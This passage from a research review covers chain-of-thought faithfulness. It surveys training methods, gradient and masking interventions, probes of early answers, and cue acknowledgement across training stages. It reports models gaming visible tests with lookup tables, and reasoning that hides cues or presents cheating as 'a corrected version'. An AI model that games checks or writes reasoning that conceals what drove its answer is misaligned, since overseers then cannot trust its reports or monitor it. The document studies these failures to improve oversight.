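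Merging the early answering and filler-token models also raised the early answering score for the other two models, from 0.097 to 0.190 for Gemma and from 0.026 to 0.121 for Qwen, but again lowered the paraphrasing score. Some merges lowered the early answering score, such as Gemma's merge of the filler-token and added-mistakes models, which scored 0.084. The published scores for merged models cover only the four perturbation tests, so it is unclear whether such large changes reduced accuracy or the unlearning score.

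### Other methods that train on altered reasoning

Earlier work tested transfer between tests less thoroughly. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) presented FRODO, a method that trains a small model to change its answer when its reasoning supports a different one. They scored it on almost the same task, using alternative reasoning written by GPT-4. They also describe a simulatability test, which would have been a better check on transfer, but don't report scores on it in their main results.

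Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, scored their models on a test they had not used in training. Their training method replaces one reasoning step with an unrelated fact, lets the model continue, and checks whether the answer changes. In the additional test, they kept the later steps unchanged instead of letting the model continue. Scores rose by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points for both models on all three datasets, though none of the six gains is large enough to be convincing alone. *LIFT*, the later version of the method, also reports gains on this test and on early answering. All of these tests reward a change in the answer, so a general rise in sensitivity to changes in the reasoning could produce the same results.

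### Explanations written after the answer

Researchers have run similar experiments on explanations that a model gives after it answers, rather than on chains of thought. These explanations make it easier to see when training on one test improves scores on another.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied three styles of explanation, in which the model names the input word that mattered most to its prediction, blanks out that word, or edits the text so that its prediction will change. An explanation counts as faithful if removing the chosen word, or making the model's own edit, changes the prediction. To build training examples, they blanked out each word in turn and found the one whose absence most lowered the probability of the model's prediction. They used two models based on Llama 2,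 which is now outdated.

On tweets labelled by sentiment, the training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 0.14 to 0.26 for naming the most influential word, from 0.11 to 0.20 for blanking it out and from 0.30 to 0.60 for editing the text. Training on correct sentiment labels produced no such gains. A model trained only to name the word also improved at the other two styles. Doi and colleagues see this as a sign of a broader ability because the styles look so different, but the styles are quite similar, since all three mainly require the model to find the most influential word.

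Only naming the word transferred reliably to new classification tasks. Training on sentiment raised the score by 0.07 on sentence pairs and 0.04 on news topics. The model picked "hate" and "not" in tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" in news stories, so it had not simply memorized a list of words. The results for other datasets need more caution, because learning to name words made the 13-billion-parameter model less accurate on them. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 65% on sentence pairs and from 82% to 60% on news topics. If the training also made its predictions less stable, removing a word would change them more often, and the score could rise without better explanations. Its accuracy on tweets rose, so this problem doesn't affect the transfer between styles there.

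In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to base their explanations on the same words in the question as their answers. They sampled five explanations per answer, scored each by the rank correlation between the words' importance for the answer and for the explanation, and used preference optimization on the best and worst. They measured importance with two methods. LIME hides random words and fits a simple model of how this affects the output, while Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a blank text to the real one.

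With LIME, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on common-sense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Supervised fine-tuning on the best explanations alone lowered it to 0.11. Sun and colleagues also found preference optimization more effective: it raised scores by an average of 0.020 across all their tests, compared with 0.013 for supervised fine-tuning.

The gains carried over to two new datasets, where scores rose by about 10% to 14% relative to the original models. On one of these, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose when the trained model explained its own answers but fell when it explained the original model's answers. So some of the transfer came from a change in how the model answered.

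Training with one measure of importance did not help with the other. Models trained with LIG scored almost the same as the original models when Admoni and colleagues measured them with LIME. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to train two models to mention an inserted phrase only if it had affected their answer. The improvement carried over well to new datasets, but only one of the models improved at all on a different kind of insertion.

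Admoni and colleagues conclude that LIME and LIG capture different notions of importance. Their data support a stronger claim, because the two methods agreed on the best of the same five explanations only about 20% of the time, which is what random choice would produce. Preferences based on LIG were therefore close to random by LIME's standard, so training on them was unlikely to raise the LIME score. The tests in FaithMATE agree more often relative to chance. Of the chains that Sun and colleagues selected with a perturbation test, the unlearning test also selected 15% to 25%, compared with the 2.5% expected from random choice among 40. Checking how often two tests agree before any training is an easy way to find out whether transfer between them is plausible.

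## Training that blocks the shortcut from question to answer

Jia and colleagues don't use faithfulness tests in training, so a model can't improve just by learning to pass one. They reward models only for correct answers or working code, as in ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning, but change how the models learn from those rewards.

When a language model writes its answer, it can use both its reasoning and the prompt. In the bottle example, the professor's opinion can therefore affect the answer without passing through the reasoning. Jia and colleagues try to stop training from strengthening this shortcut, so that the model learns to pass information from the prompt through its reasoning.

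### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. In the formulas, P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer.

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who reads only the reasoning should have little doubt about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, here the amount that the prompt adds to what the reasoning already reveals about the answer.
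- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose the model writes a sound paragraph about expanding ice and then answers A because of the professor's line. The reasoning is insufficient because it supports B, and incomplete because a reader would need to see the professor's line to predict A.

The paragraph about shrinking ice does much better. It leaves no doubt that the answer is A, so it is sufficient. That also makes it complete, because

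I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C)

and the prompt can't remove uncertainty that no longer exists. If the model copies its answer from the last line of the paragraph, the reasoning is necessary too. It therefore meets all three requirements without mentioning the professor. Jia and colleagues describe complete reasoning as having absorbed everything in the prompt that matters to the answer, but the formula can be satisfied by reasoning that contains only the resulting conclusion.

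The LessWrong post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports a similar objection from the writer nostalgebraist, that having the answer depend on the question only through the reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The shrinking-ice paragraph shows why it isn't sufficient. Zaman and Srivastava found real cases where a cue affected the answer through reasoning that didn't mention the cue. Blocking the shortcut should therefore help when the reasoning and the answer disagree, but it may do nothing about an argument that the model wrote to suit the professor.

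### Measuring the route with gradients

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model read the reasoning and calculate how uncertain it is about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they use gradients. For each word t in the text, g_t measures how strongly a tiny change in that word's internal representation would affect the model's loss on the answer. They then calculate two shares:

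Grad-DE = sum of g_t over the prompt ÷ sum of g_t over the whole text

Grad-Nec = sum of g_t over the reasoning ÷ sum of g_t over the whole text

A low Grad-DE suggests that the answer depends little on the prompt directly, and a high Grad-Nec suggests that it depends strongly on the reasoning. Because both are shares of the same total, one tends to fall when the other rises, so they aren't independent evidence. Longer reasoning can also raise Grad-Nec just by adding more words to the sum.

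Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models, using hard science questions on which a cue had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful. Another necessity measure, KL-Nec, which hides the reasoning and records how far the answer's probabilities shift, rated the DeepSeek model as more faithful, contrary to the judges. A related measure that hides the prompt was unstable when a model gave one answer nearly all the probability. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures. But two models provide only one ranking to check, and a measure that ranked them at random would agree with the judges half the time.

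### Four changes to the update

After the model's responses receive their rewards, training runs the model on them again to calculate how its weights should change. All four interventions affect only this step.

The update mask prevents the answer from attending to the prompt during this second pass. It sets the attention score between each answer word and each prompt word to −∞, which becomes a weight of zero. The model then has to predict the answer from the reasoning. A drawback is that the model learns from a different calculation than the one it used to write the response.

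The gradient mask leaves the calculation unchanged but treats the same attention scores as constants when computing the update. The answer can still draw on the professor's line, but training can't directly strengthen the answer's attention to that line.

The third method, CoT Gradient, updates the weights using only the reasoning words. A network applies the same weights at every word, and normally all the words contribute to the update. CoT Gradient changes each layer to

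Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

where X is the layer's input, W its weights, b a constant and Y its output. The mask m is 1 at reasoning words and 0 elsewhere, and sg tells the training to treat the weights as fixed. The output is the same as before. Rewards can still change how the model answers, because all words share the weights, but the update comes only from what happened at the reasoning words.

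The fourth method, FACT, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt:

disturbance = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

FACT shifts each number in the prompt's representation by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the disturbed version. This discourages the model from depending on fine details of the prompt. FACT is less targeted than the masks because the reasoning also has to draw on the disturbed prompt.

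These changes apply only during training. Afterwards, the model can again attend to the whole prompt when it answers, so any improvement has to come from its weights.

### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

The first experiment trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on arithmetic problems that included a Stanford professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so the model could reach 75% accuracy by copying it. Under ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near 75%. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them.

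All four interventions made the model mention the guess substantially more often. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have reduced copying.

The mention rate is a poor measure of whether the model acknowledges the guess, because a "mention" here only requires the guessed number to appear in the reasoning. A model that solves the problem without using a correct guess will still write that number, and a model that follows a wrong guess will write it whenever its reasoning includes the final answer.

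Jia and colleagues also tested whether the number in the reasoning affected the answer. They flipped its sign, doubled it or replaced it at random, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and compared how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities:

(shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) ÷ (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

The result is positive if the reasoning matters more and negative if the prompt does. It grew more negative under ordinary training. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero, while FACT's results were less consistent. This is better evidence than the mentions, because a number the model wrote but did not use would have no effect. But the model could still have copied the professor's guess into its reasoning and presented it as its own calculation.

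### Code repair with exploitable tests

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They could cheat by submitting a lookup table, a program that lists the expected output for each visible test. Under every method, the smaller model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common, so none of the interventions prevented the cheating.

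After ordinary training, the reasoning described genuine debugging and almost never revealed the lookup table. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the table often appeared in the reasoning as well as in the final program, most consistently with CoT Gradient. The same pattern appeared when a language model judged the reasoning, and also in the larger model.

The gradient mask did no better than ordinary training at either size, possibly because it still lets information from the prompt reach the answer. Training can't directly strengthen that path, but it can change how later parts of the network use the information. The update mask and CoT Gradient both prevent this change at the answer words.

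In one published example of the improvement, the prompt told the model not to hardcode the tests. With all three successful methods, the model's reasoning criticized the faulty program and then introduced the lookup table as "a corrected version". The criticism identified real bugs with FACT, but with CoT Gradient and the update mask it listed generic faults, such as failing to handle empty input. A reader can see what the model is about to submit, but the model doesn't admit that it is cheating. The table is also visible in the final program, so in this case the reasoning gives a monitor little extra information.

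The sufficiency and gradient measures mostly improved along with these disclosures. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because if the reasoning contains a draft of the program, the model can copy the draft and the final program is easy to predict.

### Mathematics with cues only at test time

The third experiment tests transfer. Jia and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics problems without cues, using either ordinary reinforcement learning or CoT Gradient. They then added wrong cues to 1,000 held-out problems. Since the training contained no cues, the model couldn't have learned a special way of handling them. In this respect, the experiment tests transfer more cleanly than training on one cue and testing on another.

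The model trained with CoT Gradient and the one trained ordinarily were about equally accurate without cues and followed wrong cues about equally often. When answers followed a cue, the reasoning mentioned it less and less over ordinary training, both explicitly and implicitly. With CoT Gradient, the rate of implicit mentions levelled off at around 0.9 and the rate of explicit mentions stayed stable.

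The explicit rate is closer to a measure of acknowledgement, and CoT Gradient preserved it but did not increase it. The implicit rate is harder to interpret. If it only requires the cued number to appear in the reasoning, as in the arithmetic experiment, then when the model follows the cue, its reasoning counts whenever it states the model's answer. A rate of 0.9 could therefore mean mainly that the reasoning leads to the answer the model gives.

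Even that would be a benefit, because the baseline's reasoning increasingly failed to show where its answer came from. CoT Gradient also scored better on the sufficiency measure, including among answers that followed a cue. But the model could still be writing a mathematical version of the shrinking-ice paragraph. Ruling this out would require a strict judge of whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue, and a count of false alarms.

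The evidence also comes from only one intervention on one fairly small model. The two masks required too much compute for this experiment because the compute they need grows with the square of the text's length, and Jia and colleagues report no transfer result for FACT. CoT Gradient leaves the reward unchanged, so a developer could combine it with training that rewards acknowledgement, but they did not test this.

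### Rewarding words that affect the answer

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) is also meant to make answers depend more on the reasoning, but by changing the reward. After the model writes a response, the method weakens the answer's attention to all of the reasoning, then uses 200 optimization steps to find which words need that attention restored to make the correct answer probable again. The model earns a reward for reasoning whose words matter in this way, as well as for a correct answer.

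A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was trained on school mathematics and general knowledge questions with the shortcut from question to answer blocked. Its reasoning was 44% shorter on the mathematics and 46% shorter on the general knowledge questions than that of a model trained only for correct answers. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts hardly changed. On the mathematics, the reasoning contained proportionally more numbers and fewer common words such as "the".

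The model seems to have learned to leave out words that contributed little. This makes its reasoning more efficient, but short reasoning can also fail to mention the professor. Höth and colleagues did not test faithfulness on the training tasks or elsewhere, and they leave this to future work. They describe influence on the answer as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also warn that the reward might discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which help a model correct its mistakes.

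### Hiding the question when the model answers

A stricter approach hides the question whenever the model answers, during both training and use. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model reads the question, writes a short chain of thought and then answers from that text alone. Training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable. On five sets of problems, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for a version that could still see the question.

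They then tested both versions on damaged reasoning, which was not part of the training. The version that answered without seeing the question lost 25.0 percentage points more accuracy than the comparison model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 11.2 points more on simple word problems. It lost 1.5 points less on long additions. But the comparison model could still read the question when its reasoning was damaged. Even an identical model would probably do worse without the question, so these results don't show that the training made the model rely more on its reasoning when the question is visible.

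Another test gives better evidence that the reasoning contains usable information. As training progressed, Llama's reasoning on school mathematics also became more helpful to three other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, so it probably wasn't a code that only Llama could use.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards. They consider this unlikely because the reasoning is short and the training penalizes reasoning that strays from what the original model would write. They also argue that a model can't reliably solve a hard problem just by reading the question. That is plausible for adding fifteen numbers, but less so for ARC-Challenge, where *CASE* reports that replacing the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with dots changed only 14% of its answers.

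*CASE* combines training with a mask that stops the answer from attending to the question. The training examples include reasoning that supports a different answer, prompts with a professor's misleading opinion, and reasoning without its question. The overall score combines the filler-token and early-answering tests with two others, one that swaps the reasoning and one that swaps the question. The table shows scores on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions. The models in the last column were trained on yes-or-no questions from another dataset.

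| Model | Original | Trained on ARC-Easy, no mask | Mask, no training | Trained on other dataset, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.165 | 0.217 | 0.627 | 0.614 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.279 | 0.189 | 0.580 | 0.626 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.401 | 0.392 | 0.647 | 0.696 |

Most of the gain on new datasets comes from the mask, which works on any dataset without training, though the paper presents the high scores as evidence of transfer. Training on the other dataset added about 0.05 to the mask-only score for two models and slightly lowered it for Llama. Training without the mask did help on the tests closest to its examples. For instance, when the researchers swapped the question but kept the reasoning, Llama changed its answer 23% of the time instead of 36%.

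The mask also doesn't force the model to answer from the visible text alone, because the model's internal representations of the reasoning words can carry information about the question, and the answer can still use them. *CASE* defines reasoning as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Deleting the question, so that the trained Llama reads only the text of its reasoning, enforces this more strictly than the mask does. But the model then scored 0.374 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.646 with the mask.

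## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Written reasoning doesn't show whether the model's answer was already settled when it read the question. Researchers therefore look for the answer in the model's activations after it has read the prompt but before it writes any reasoning.

### Reading the answer from the activations

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total serves as a prediction, for example of whether the model will eventually answer yes or no. Most probes learn their weights through training, but a difference-of-means probe only subtracts one average from another:

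w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here μ_yes is the average activation on questions the model went on to answer with yes, and μ_no is the same for no. The score of a new question with activation x is the cosine similarity between x and w:

score = (x · w) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖w‖)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, with averages of (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. Then w is (2, −1). A new activation of (4, 1) scores 0.76, which points to yes, and (1, 3) scores −0.14, which points to no.

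In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Cox and colleagues used this probe on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, across four yes-or-no tasks. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they took the activation at the final colon. They built each probe from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. In a separate test on 50 correct responses per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with dots or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer.

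| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. AUC is another name for AUROC, and a score of 0.5 is chance. The figures are for the best layer in each model, which slightly inflates them.

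The probes detected more than the correct answer. The smallest Qwen got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected anachronisms perfectly would have matched its answers only 67% of the time. The probe's AUC was 0.988, so it must have predicted many of the model's mistakes too.

Probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. For example, reasoning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy from 65% to 90%. But a weak probe doesn't prove that the answer is still undecided. On the same task, the two smaller Qwen models kept all 50 answers when dots replaced their reasoning, although their probes reached only about 0.7 at the colon. The models could evidently answer those questions without reasoning.

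### Steering the early answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the models used what the probe found, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at one layer as the model wrote each token, pushing correct "yes" answers towards no and correct "no" answers towards yes. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Adding w flipped more answers than adding the random vectors for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random vectors affected least.

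The reasoning often changed along with the answer. One model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

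These examples look like rationalization, but they are not typical of the flipped answers. In a sample of 200, a judge model found only a false premise in 47, only a conclusion that did not follow in 40, and both faults in 108. Such incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the flips probably came from general damage to the model.

The steering also covered the tokens that state the final answer, so it may have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" directly without changing an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer.

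They repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Probes on this model were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering with the probe's direction had barely more effect than steering with random vectors, even on anachronisms. The model's answer could therefore sometimes be predicted before it wrote its reasoning, but there was no sign that the model depended on the direction the probe had found.

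### How the answer settles during the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer partway through its reasoning, the later steps should matter less. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer shrank:

score = (original margin − margin after corruption) ÷ |original margin| × 100

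The margin is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and for the best alternative. A result of 100 means that a mistake in the reasoning eliminated the model's preference for the correct answer. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B both scored above 96, and Gemma 2 9B scored 61. On logic puzzles with invented words, all three models were at least 99% accurate, but DeepSeek-Coder scored 84, Llama scored 21, and Gemma scored −52, which means that the mistake strengthened Gemma's preference for the correct answer.

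Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and then decays, but the peaks in their table range more widely, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. On the logic puzzles, influence peaked at the last step for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there were no later steps in which it could decay. They also note that a small effect late in the reasoning may only mean that the earlier, intact steps were already enough to reach the answer.

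Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three newer models after each sentence and made them answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which the paper calls the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across four datasets, GPT-OSS 20B reached the boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, while a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model reached it after 13% to 23%. These figures exclude the easiest questions, those that a model answered correctly without reasoning.

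They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on harder mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% after it. When they changed half of the numbers, 27% of answers stayed the same for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the errors came after the boundary. But changing half of the later numbers still changed 28% of answers, so the later text can matter.

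The difficulty of the question has a large effect on whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used attention probes, which learn which earlier tokens to draw on, because ordinary linear probes did no better than chance partway through long reasoning. They compared the probes with a language model given the reasoning so far and used to identify which answer, if any, that reasoning had reached.

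On general knowledge questions from MMLU, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident at the beginning and never fell below that. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its probe kept more of its lead over the reader on the hard questions.

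#### Early confidence as a warning sign

Cues can also make a model confident too early. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, gave models mathematics problems with a note that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer. They counted a response as a shortcut if the model got the problem right with the note and wrong without it. Models tended to reach high confidence sooner in shortcut responses than on problems they could solve by themselves. Easier problems can't explain this, since the models failed the shortcut problems without the note.

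For Qwen2.5-3B, early confidence separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.784 on mathematics but only 0.637 on code. These rose to 0.874 and 0.774 after reinforcement learning had taught the model to exploit answers placed in the prompt without any explanation. Early confidence is therefore useful evidence of a shortcut, but too unreliable to identify one by itself.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, linked early confidence to faulty reasoning. On common-sense questions, responses whose confidence built gradually averaged 0.17 flaws, compared with 0.47 for other responses. On GPQA the relative difference was much smaller, 2.50 against 2.78.

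A language model counted the flaws, and one of the paper's examples casts doubt on that model's judgement. In the example, the question is which ideas a man called James might not like. The tested model reasons that he would favour "control model" and answers "manual". The paper treats this as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, but it makes sense to rule out an idea James would favour when looking for one he might not like.

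### An early answer is not enough to make reasoning unfaithful

These studies provide strong evidence that a probe can decode the answer early, at least on easy questions. They provide weaker evidence that models use what the probe finds, mainly from steering small models that had no special training in reasoning. Even if models do use this early answer, their reasoning may still be faithful.

A model's early answer can still change during the reasoning. On the anachronism task, the probes predicted final answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning overturned most of the answers tested. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model drops it when given a good enough reason. Because the task had only two options, some of those changes might reflect confusion, but they show that the early answer was not final.

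Models also revise answers in reasoning that nobody has edited. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, with confidence that rose to 90%. At step 38 the reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Across the model's MMLU responses, Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. Expressions of doubt therefore tend to reflect some real uncertainty, although the researchers found no consistent link between when the text changed course and when the probe's prediction changed.

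*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a small example of the same kind. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-8B nearly always recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In five of six responses that correctly recommended driving, a second model, trained to interpret activations, still decoded "walk" from Qwen3-8B's activations just before the recommendation. Six responses to one question are very little evidence, but they are consistent with Qwen3-8B making a first guess and later overriding it.

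Strong first guesses are harder to change. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) found that when Mistral-7B, an older model, was confident before reasoning, it usually stayed right or stayed wrong afterwards. That could be a bias in the reasoning, or the model may have found no reason to change its answer. A model that properly checks its first guess and finds it correct will also give the same answer before and after, but the check still has a purpose because it could have shown that the guess was wrong.

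Easy questions may need no reasoning. Lanham and colleagues noted that reasoning written after a decision can still be faithful. It would be misleading, though, if it described a search that never took place. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% on one answer. The written reasoning misreports how sure the model was, but it may still give the right grounds for the answer.

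When a prompt contains a cue, the reason for the model's answer matters more than when the model chose it. The paragraph about shrinking ice hides the professor's influence whether the model chose A before or after writing it.

### Probing a model before and after faithfulness training

No published study seems to fit answer probes to the same model before and after faithfulness training. Some evidence about internal changes comes from other methods. Gupta and colleagues found that the same attention heads still carried cues after consistency training, Sun and colleagues measured the effects of unlearning, and Jia and colleagues used gradients. None of these studies shows when the model settles on its answer.

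Gai and colleagues came closest to training against early answers. Their reinforcement learning method interrupts each response at several points and penalizes the model for reaching the correct answer too soon. On hard arithmetic puzzles, this raised accuracy by 42 percentage points and lowered flawed reasoning by 48. The trained models were also more open about misleading content in the prompt on a safety benchmark. But a model could avoid the penalty by learning to answer badly when interrupted, even if it had already settled on an answer. The higher accuracy suggests that better reasoning explains at least part of the result. A probe not used in training would be a good way to check.

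#### Lessons from ordinary post-training

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) is a useful model for the missing experiment. It compares versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of ordinary training as they add long numbers. Probes read the carried digits about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after the final reinforcement learning. But when Dalton gave each version's reasoning to the others, they all answered more accurately from the final version's text.

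Dalton also tried to change the carried digit by replacing activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 test pairs, this never produced the sum that the new carry implied. A more elaborate method succeeded in 1.6% of pairs for the earlier version and 12.5% for the final one. Probes could easily decode the digit, but these interventions didn't show that the model used it in the form the probes had found. The interventions may also have targeted the wrong place.

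Interrupting the model gave different results from the probes. The model could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, but it did much worse partway through and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of responses in any comparison had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later check. Dalton warns that an interruption in the middle of a calculation can prompt the model to give an intermediate number, so the drop doesn't mean it forgot the sum. A before-and-after study should therefore use both probes and interruptions.

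#### The experiment

The experiment needs three models: the original, one with faithfulness training, and a control with the same amount of training on ordinary responses. All three answer the same questions, with and without cues, including cues held out of training. The questions should have at least three options. Researchers would label a question easy if the original model can answer it without reasoning and hard if it can't, and use the same labels for all three models.

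Researchers would then fit new probes to each model, because training can change how a model represents an answer. If a probe from the original model fails on the trained one but a new probe succeeds, the information is still present but has moved or changed form. They would also train a classifier on only the words of the question, to measure how well the answer can be predicted without looking inside the model.

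Probes can't show whether the model uses the early answer, so the experiment also needs interventions. Researchers could steer the early answer and stop before the model states its final one, as Cox and colleagues suggest. They could also replace the reasoning with a coherent argument for another option. For training that is meant to make a model work out its answers in the text, the results on hard questions might look like this:

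| Measurement | The computation changed | Only the text changed |
|---|---|---|
| New probe before the reasoning | Predicts the final answer less well than before | Predicts it as well as before |
| Steering the early answer | Flips fewer final answers | Flips as many as before |
| Argument for another option | The model follows it more often | The model follows it no more often |
| Written reasoning | May look the same | Looks more careful or more open |

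No single row would settle the matter. A drop in the probe's accuracy might mean that the model now stores its answer in a form a linear probe can't read, so the intervention results would need to agree with the probe's. On easy questions, the probe should still work after successful training, because the model still has the knowledge to answer them. If the probe failed there too, the training might have damaged that knowledge or hidden it from the probe. The control also matters, because ordinary training can change the probe's accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that ordinary training of OLMo 2 7B raised a probe's accuracy from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning.

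Consistency training has a different aim, so the relevant measurement is how far a cue moves the early answer. Suppose the professor's suggestion raises the probe's probability for A from 10% to 70% in the original model. If it raises the probability only to 15% after training, the cue has less influence on the early answer. If the probability still reaches 70% but the model answers B, the model has learned to override the cue later, which is also a change in the computation.

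Training a model to acknowledge cues can succeed without changing how it chooses its answers. The professor might still raise the probability of A from 10% to 70%, but the model would now mention his influence. That would make its reasoning more faithful, provided the acknowledgements are accurate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) changes a prompt and compares the shift in an internal probe with the shift in the model's stated forecast. Researchers could check the acknowledgements in a similar way, by comparing the probe's shift towards A with what the reasoning says about the professor. If the acknowledgements are accurate, they should be common where he changes the early answer and then the final one, and rare where he changes neither. If they became equally common in both cases, the model would only have learned to mention professors, whether or not they influenced its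 answer.

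## How faithfulness changes across the training stages of released models

Developers pretrain a language model on large amounts of text, then apply supervised fine-tuning, and many add preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Most released models have had no training aimed at faithfulness, but comparing versions saved between these training stages can show whether a model that acknowledges cues after one stage still does so after the next.

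### Four versions of Olmo 3

In a 2026 study, Dhoot compared four public versions of the open model Olmo 3, one from the end of each training stage. Dhoot used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that the pretrained model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Dhoot then added a cue to every prompt, a block of metadata that gave a wrong option as the answer, and had each version answer every question 20 times. When a response gave that wrong option, a judge model classified the reasoning as either concealing the cue or being open about it.

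| Version | Gives the planted answer | Conceals the cue when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 10% | Most often of the four |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Nearly 20%, the highest | 43%, the lowest |
| After preference optimization | Slightly less often | Above 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | Least often of the four | About the same |

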